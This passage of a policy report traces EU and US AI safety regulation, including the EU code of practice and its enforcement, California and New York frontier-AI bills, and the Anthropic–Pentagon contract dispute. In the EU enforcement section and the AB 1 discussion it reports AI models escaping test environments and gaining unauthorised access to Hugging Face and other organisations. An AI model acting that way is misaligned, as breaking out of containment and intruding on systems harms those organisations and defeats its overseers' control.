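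The order of events and the matching wording suggest, but don't prove, that the companies influenced the change. They also had a respectable legal argument, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate too. The chairs may have found that persuasive on its merits. In the introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they thank participants for feedback "resulting in substantial changes", but that phrase doesn't show which comments led to which changes. Outsiders could therefore compare the successive drafts and still not know which reasons had prevailed.

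The confidential papers also support Naurin's finding that business lobbyists use much the same arguments in private as in public. Google and Microsoft told governments that the code went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation, which Meta was also saying openly. Publishing the papers in January would probably not have changed their tone, but it would have let campaign groups answer the point about discrimination before the third draft instead of after it.

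Companies had less success in opposing outside evaluation. A non-profit representative quoted in the investigation said they had resisted it, though far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The final text requires independent evaluators to test the most advanced models unless a model is as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work and developers have some say over who counts as qualified.

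The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also left out key performance indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a company is keeping a commitment. In it, the chairs said they had strengthened the reporting duties instead and told participants not to expect indicators in the final version. Without an agreed measure, outsiders will find it harder to catch a developer breaking a commitment.

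The third draft further weakened protections for copyright holders. The second had prohibited "copyright infringing uses of the model", while the third asked for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. When the final text appeared, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said model providers had "obtained important concessions" (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

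### Who signed in the summer of 2025

The US government and European companies both pressed for delay. Euronews (2025) reported that in April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code and also pushed for a pause in applying the Act. At the start of July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied publicly that there would be no pause.

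Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. By the end of the month Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI had all agreed to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a participant's website. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, which do not include Meta or the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

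In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said publicly that the company would not sign the code without significant changes, so it would have lost some credibility by signing a text it still disliked. Google had only expressed doubt about taking part, so it broke no promise when it signed, and it continued to warn that the rules could slow AI in Europe. The episode fits the earlier distinction between vows and warnings, although Meta may simply have disliked the code more than Google did.

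Meta's refusal did no obvious damage to the safety commitments. None of the other leading US developers rejected the whole code, and xAI's partial signature suggests that copyright was the more divisive subject. Meta's dispute was also more about how the Act applied than about whether developers should manage serious risks. Most importantly, Meta's rivals gained little by copying it because the Act, unlike a purely voluntary pledge, binds Meta whether or not it signs the code.

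The threat of refusal may have had more effect before July. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory, adding that the drafters therefore wanted to give the companies enough to get them to sign. If that is right, a negotiation ran alongside the open consultation, and only the developers had leverage in it because they could refuse to sign.

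### What openness changed

Openness helped critics object to the code but did less to help them change it. Because the chairs published each draft, campaign groups could see when discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list of risks and could protest while the text was still unfinished. They could not have done this with a confidential contract. But the clearest changes between the second and third drafts favoured the companies, and the public protests that followed reversed little of this.

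The effect on legitimacy was mixed. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared a weaker code without them, though one representative worried that taking part would let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result. Inviting a thousand participants creates an expectation of influence, and the separate workshops made the disappointment worse. In a peer-reviewed study, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón raise the concern of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage. They find that the EU is giving large technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules that govern them, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*.

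Having independent chairs write the code gave it some distance from both the companies and the officials, but it also let the Commission disclaim responsibility for a provision that may conflict with the law. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse developers, in some circumstances, from keeping the energy-use records that the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026, the Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend it.

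### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

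The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the office as very cooperative until then. The office now expects companies to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. Signing therefore gives a company a ready way to answer the office's questions but does not exempt it from them.

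Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made the requests public two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the office was asking leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. She said some developers had received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta's refusal to sign brought it closer scrutiny.

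Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Panel members sign confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, but the Commission published Virkkunen's opening remarks. In them, she said the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She again named no companies, at the meeting or in a speech in Dublin on 14 October.

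Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic on the day of the Dublin speech. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission thus confirmed the names, but the questions and answers remain confidential.

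The press reports also started a useful legal debate about how far the Act covers models before release, a question that affects every frontier developer. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Outsiders can now argue the question before the Commission settles it.

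A formal investigation would not necessarily make much more public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs these investigations, does not require the European Commission to announce that it has opened one. It gives the accused company access to the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, and it gives the public no access. It also allows the Commission to demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, and refers to commitments that a developer offers and the Commission then makes binding. The two sides could negotiate such commitments without the open drafts and comment periods that produced the code.

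Under the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can release information that a company calls confidential if the Commission finds that the information is not really secret or that a greater interest requires disclosure, but it must give the company at least a week's notice. Unless the Commission uses that power, the public record of how the agents escaped will depend largely on what OpenAI, Anthropic and the breached organisations choose to disclose.

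## California's AI safety bills, 2024–2026

A bill in the California legislature leaves a fuller record than the EU's code of practice did. The legislature publishes every version with its date, its committees list the groups that support and oppose the bill, and companies often release their letters to legislators. Outsiders can therefore sometimes match a company's request to the change that followed it.

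### SB 1047 and its critics

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Wiener meant it to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments between March and August.

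The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and have a way to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and they could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2028, and a later version moved the date up to 2026.

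Most of the argument was about the duty to take reasonable care. Californians can already sue a careless company after it harms them. Early versions of SB 1047 would also have let the state fine a developer for poor precautions before anyone was hurt. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the duty, because a lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe that kills thousands or bankrupts the company responsible. Opponents replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials would be guessing.

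Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and worked at Meta at the time, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter. Amendments had by then limited that requirement to copies the developer controlled, so part of her objection was out of date. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

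### Two company letters

In a letter dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers only after harm had occurred, and to treat the quality of a developer's safety plan as evidence of how careful it had been. It also asked legislators to remove a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule requiring cloud-computing companies to check who their largest customers are.

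The version of 19 August met much of this. It removed the division but kept the customer checks. It allowed fines only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release. It also removed a criminal penalty for lying to the regulator, after start-up founders complained that developers could go to jail. Wiener said publicly that some of the changes came from Anthropic.

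Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic had published a conditional offer of support, which carries less risk of deadlock than a vow. Because the offer was public, legislators could see what would win the company over. The public could also compare the offer with Anthropic's response, which was cooler than the support it had offered, although legislators had not met all its conditions.

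OpenAI also wrote on 21 August to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that leaving California would not help a company because the bill covered anyone doing business there. Since Kwon's letter gave legislators no wording to change, it made more sense as an argument for a veto than for amendments.

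### The veto

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

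The public dispute does not by itself explain the veto, because legislators had heard the same objections and passed the bill anyway. The decision then fell to the governor, and the public record does not show which private conversations influenced him over the following month. Opposition from Pelosi and well-known researchers probably made a veto easier to defend. But the large developers would also have opposed these duties in a private negotiation, without having to answer Wiener in public.

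### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li's selection worried some supporters of SB 1047, but the group's draft report of March 2025 endorsed several of their ideas, including whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. The report focused mainly on transparency and took no position on any particular bill.

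The public had three weeks to comment. Anthropic published a response in which it welcomed the emphasis on transparency and noted that many of the recommendations matched what companies already did. The final report in June kept the main recommendations and added that evidence had grown since March that models could help novices make weapons and that models could escape human control. That addition could have come from new test results just as easily as from comments, so the consultation's effect is harder to trace than that of Anthropic's 2024 letter.

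Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In July, Bennett (2025), in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, still listed those subjects and recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0. That vote is poor evidence of consensus on safety rules because Wiener added the main duties on developers after the bill passed the Senate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presented the finished bill as the next step after SB 1047, the veto and the working group.

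In August OpenAI wrote to Newsom again, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. Wiener didn't adopt this, although the final law lets the state accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. The amendments of 5 September set out the bill's final duties (California Legislature, 2025) and dropped a plan for outside audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) predicted a replay of the previous year's debate, but Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

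The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the law that Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it, with redactions | The same |
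| Dangerous models | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No equivalent |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
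| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, and some contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on serious risks |
| Cloud-computing customers | Provider must check the largest ones | No equivalent |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

The legislature kept the duties to disclose and dropped most of the duties that would have restricted what a developer could do. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, in his veto message, was that it selected models by size. That doesn't explain the changes, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and focuses on even richer companies. A crude threshold does less harm when the law only requires reports, which may be why Newsom accepted it the second time. But the changes suggest that the duty of care and the large fines mattered more than the threshold.

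The pattern roughly fits Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputes over a norm's application and over its validity. Few companies denied that a developer should have a safety plan. Companies argued mostly about what the plan should contain and who should read it. Many opponents rejected the norm that a state should judge a model's safety before it had hurt anyone, and that norm disappeared from the law.

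The fight over SB 1047 may therefore have made it easier to agree on a weaker rule. Wiener learned which provisions the governor would refuse, and Amodei's August letter had already named published safety plans as one of the bill's main benefits. But by 2025 the large developers had also promised such plans in voluntary pledges, and most had just signed a European code that required them, so SB 53 required little that they had not already accepted elsewhere.

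The negotiations over SB 53 also did not stay open until the end. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that technology companies had lobbied to weaken the bill before it passed. Winshell's later *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed which workers the law protects. The committee heard the bill on 11 September, six days after the last amendments, so critics could read the new wording but had little time to organise against it.

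### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, then sign it on the understanding that legislators will enact the changes, called a chapter amendment, in their next session. Journalists reported in early December that Governor Kathy Hochul's office had proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53. Hochul signed the act later that month after reaching a deal with its sponsors. The deal removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting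 incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Outsiders could compare the text that passed with the text the two sides agreed on, and a leak also revealed Hochul's opening position. They learned much less about the reasons for the changes. No hearing recorded why the sponsors gave up the ban on release or what they got in return.

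New York's private negotiations produced a result close to the one California had reached through public argument. The two cases are not independent, because Governor Hochul had a finished California law to copy, and that law existed partly because of the public fight over SB 1047. The similar results therefore don't show that openness made little difference.

### Election spending

Both sides also put pressure on legislators through elections. In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own committees, including one for state races in California. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First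 Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. The group announced its choice in November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the act. The timing doesn't show that the money influenced Hochul. But the group also showed every other legislator that sponsoring such a bill might make them a target, and it had to announce its choice publicly to do that.

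The advertisements did little to improve public understanding of AI. One attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration authorities, and did not mention testing or incident reports. Chambers's worry about shallow public reasons applies even more strongly to an advertisement that avoids the disputed subject altogether.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, the first day of a new legislative session, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53, introduced AB 1 to strengthen that law. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives the summer's incidents as the reason. It was unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical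 incident only if it causes death or injury, and breaking into another company's computers usually causes neither.

AB 1 would cover the summer's incidents and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would also have to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to their systems and staff. The state, not the developer, would assign the evaluators. The bill also lowers the size threshold to 10²⁵ calculations, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's emergency office could order a developer to suspend a model's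 training, use or release.

SB 1047 had included both outside checks and the power to stop a dangerous model, and AB 1 would restore them in a stronger form. SB 53 therefore looks more like a pause in the dispute than a settlement. The drafters of AB 1 could draw on two years of argument, but the incidents seem to have done more to revive these duties.

SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, goes further by regulating the pace of AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main limits, which would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The first caps the share of its computing power a developer can use for that research. The second makes a developer wait a set period before using a new model to speed up its own AI research, although it could sell the model in the meantime. Large developers would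 also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power. From July 2027 the emergency office could impose further limits, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

The bill leaves both the cap and the waiting period blank. If legislators set the cap at 40%, a developer that now uses 60% of its million chips for research would have to cut that use from 600,000 chips to 400,000. If it later expanded to 1.5 million chips, it could again use 600,000 for research. A cap on research's share of computing power can slow a developer quickly, but the effect weakens as the developer's total computing power grows.

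Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms carry more weight. They mainly worry that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may outperform an older one above it, so developers could do their research with smaller models. They also object that the bill would not require independent checks of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

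The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both bills with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Bonta is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bills in a personal capacity. One OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, approves of AB 1 but doubts that capping a share of computing power is a good way to slow research. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, and replies that their main restrictions fall on the largest developers. His reply is fair about who bears the costs, but those developers could still influence how the state measures computing power.

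Executives of several frontier developers had called for pacing during 2026, which makes it harder for their companies to reject SB 27 in principle. Becker said at a press conference that discussions with AI companies had shown how "terrified" they were of the risks (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). That account is much harder to check than a published letter. The same day, other senators introduced a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026), which may make a cap look like a compromise.

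The most serious threat to the bills may be a bipartisan draft in Congress, which Newsweek describes as overriding state laws on AI development for three years. It could block both bills even if they pass. Time is also short, because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. SB 27 would ordinarily need that majority to take effect in April. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would then have to decide whether to sign it.

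## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

The US military rarely publishes the terms on which it buys software, but much of its negotiation with Anthropic became public. Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, both discussed their dispute in the press while they were still bargaining, and a lawsuit then put their emails on the public record. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled mostly for Anthropic.

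### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model after the military had installed it.

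In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new military platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about these two restrictions by email and exchanged draft wording.

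The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the restrictions "just not workable" because the department drew no line between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out. According to Lin's order, the emails stayed respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

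### How the talks became public

Both sides began by stating general principles publicly. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. All the developers could then see what the department wanted, which made a concession to one of them harder to justify. That same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, so it could expect to benefit from expressing those views publicly.

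Anonymous sources then described the negotiation itself to journalists. Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the resulting "noise". In mid-February a senior Pentagon official threatened Anthropic through the press. The official said the department was close to naming the company a "supply chain risk" and would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries. It would require military contractors to stop using Claude, at least in their defence work.

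The officials had reasons to want the dispute to be public. One source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight. The department was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, the quarrel was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. Those three companies were watching to see what would happen to a company that refused, and they may have been a more important audience than voters and customers.

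Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. That evening, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a private conversation from December. Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and Amodei's answer had outraged him. The story helped the department by making Anthropic's restrictions sound dangerous. Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the conversation.

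The court record suggests how that could happen. Michael said in a declaration that, at a 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. Michael had described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. What Anthropic's leaders reportedly said fits both descriptions, and a general imagining missiles in the air would probably react as Michael did.

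### The deadline of 27 February

In the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the department did not dispute. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

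Amodei made the threats public on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. This is a good debating point but not conclusive, because a government can need a product and still distrust its maker. The statement presented the company's case to staff, customers and the public before the department could act, but it also made any later retreat very visible.

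The negotiators were still working on the text. The Decoder, citing *The Atlantic* and the *New York Times*, reports that on the morning of 27 February Hegseth's team was ready to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic regarded as loopholes. By the afternoon the remaining obstacle was that Michael wanted permission to collect and process bulk data about Americans from commercial sources. Amodei said in a memo to staff that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data" (Dataconomy).

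At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The military and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the department later conceded in court that no law allowed him to order this ban. In Lin's view, announcing a punishment online before starting the formal process made sense only as an attempt to make an example of the company.

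### Whether the talks had ended

The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork over the next few days while it continued to negotiate with Anthropic. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

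Also on 4 March, *The Information*, a technology news site, published the staff memo Amodei had written on 27 February. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new defence contract as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies". The leak helped neither side in the negotiations. On 5 March Amodei announced the designation in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), apologised for the memo's tone and denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He also wrote that the two sides had been having "productive conversations" over the previous several days.

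The same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations. Michael then posted that there was "no active @DeptofWar negotiation" with the company. Both statements could have been true, since Amodei was describing the past few days and Michael the present. But each man also had a reason for his choice of words. Talk of progress reassured Anthropic's customers, more than a hundred of whom had contacted it in alarm. Michael's denial kept the department from appearing to seek a deal with a supplier it had just called a threat to the country.

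Outsiders learned about Michael's email only because Anthropic filed it in court, and Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported it three weeks later. The email damaged the department's case because Michael had written the risk assessment while he was the chief negotiator. The department's regulations assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The Next Web adds that Michael's financial disclosures showed he held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

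Anthropic's public account is also open to question. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The public record does not show what the executive said.

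### Who should set the limits

The department appealed to democratic accountability. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president over how the military behaves, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Officials also told Axios that the military could not work if it had to debate individual uses with a supplier, before or after the fact.

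Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He raised three kinds of objection, and any one of them could fail without undermining the others.

The argument from conscience is that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values, and Anthropic should not supply AI for them. The argument from reliability is narrower because it objects only to current models. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current models made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without human control, and he offered to work with the department on improving them. Military testers could check his claim about the models' mistakes.

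The third argument is that the law has gaps. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law does not prevent this, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before AI could do this.

This third argument weakens the department's case more than the other two do. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI in this way, so the word "lawful" does not reflect a limit that elected legislators chose for it. Much of the rule on autonomous weapons is a department directive, which a secretary can rewrite without Congress. But this is far from showing that a company should fill the gap. If Anthropic's limits were looser than the public wanted instead of stricter, few people would accept its judgement as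 a substitute for legislation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department, tries to distinguish refusing to sell a product from controlling it after the sale. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). This is the best version of the department's case, but it does not fit the facts well, because the restrictions were in the terms from the start and the department wanted to change them. Accountability gives the department a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed, but it does not explain why the department also had to label Anthropic a security risk.

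### OpenAI's agreement and the other developers

OpenAI reached its own agreement on classified work on 27 February, the day of the deadline, and published the main clauses the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier classified AI contract, including Anthropic's. It lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

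The published clauses are less firm than that list. They first allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. On surveillance, the first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the existing surveillance laws. It did not mention purchased data, which Amodei had raised publicly two days earlier.

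On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including by tracking people with commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and did not mention critics. But the fact that it rewrote a defence contract over a weekend suggests it was under pressure, and publishing the clauses had let outsiders see what was missing. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that begins with a different purpose.

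OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on contract wording. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved, which it says will let it check that the department respects the red lines. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the military used Claude. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover. It says later changes in the law will not loosen the contract, because the text refers to current rules. The published clauses support this claim best for autonomous weapons, where they cite a directive by its date. The surveillance clauses mostly name laws without specifying a version. The public cannot see whether either side complies.

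OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. A senior State Department official, Jeremy Lewin, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected (Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). A source had already told Axios that xAI was willing to accept all lawful uses at any classification level. Google declined to comment at that stage. Officials said they were confident it would agree, but people familiar with the talks were less sure. Google had abandoned an earlier project to analyse drone footage after a staff revolt in 2018.

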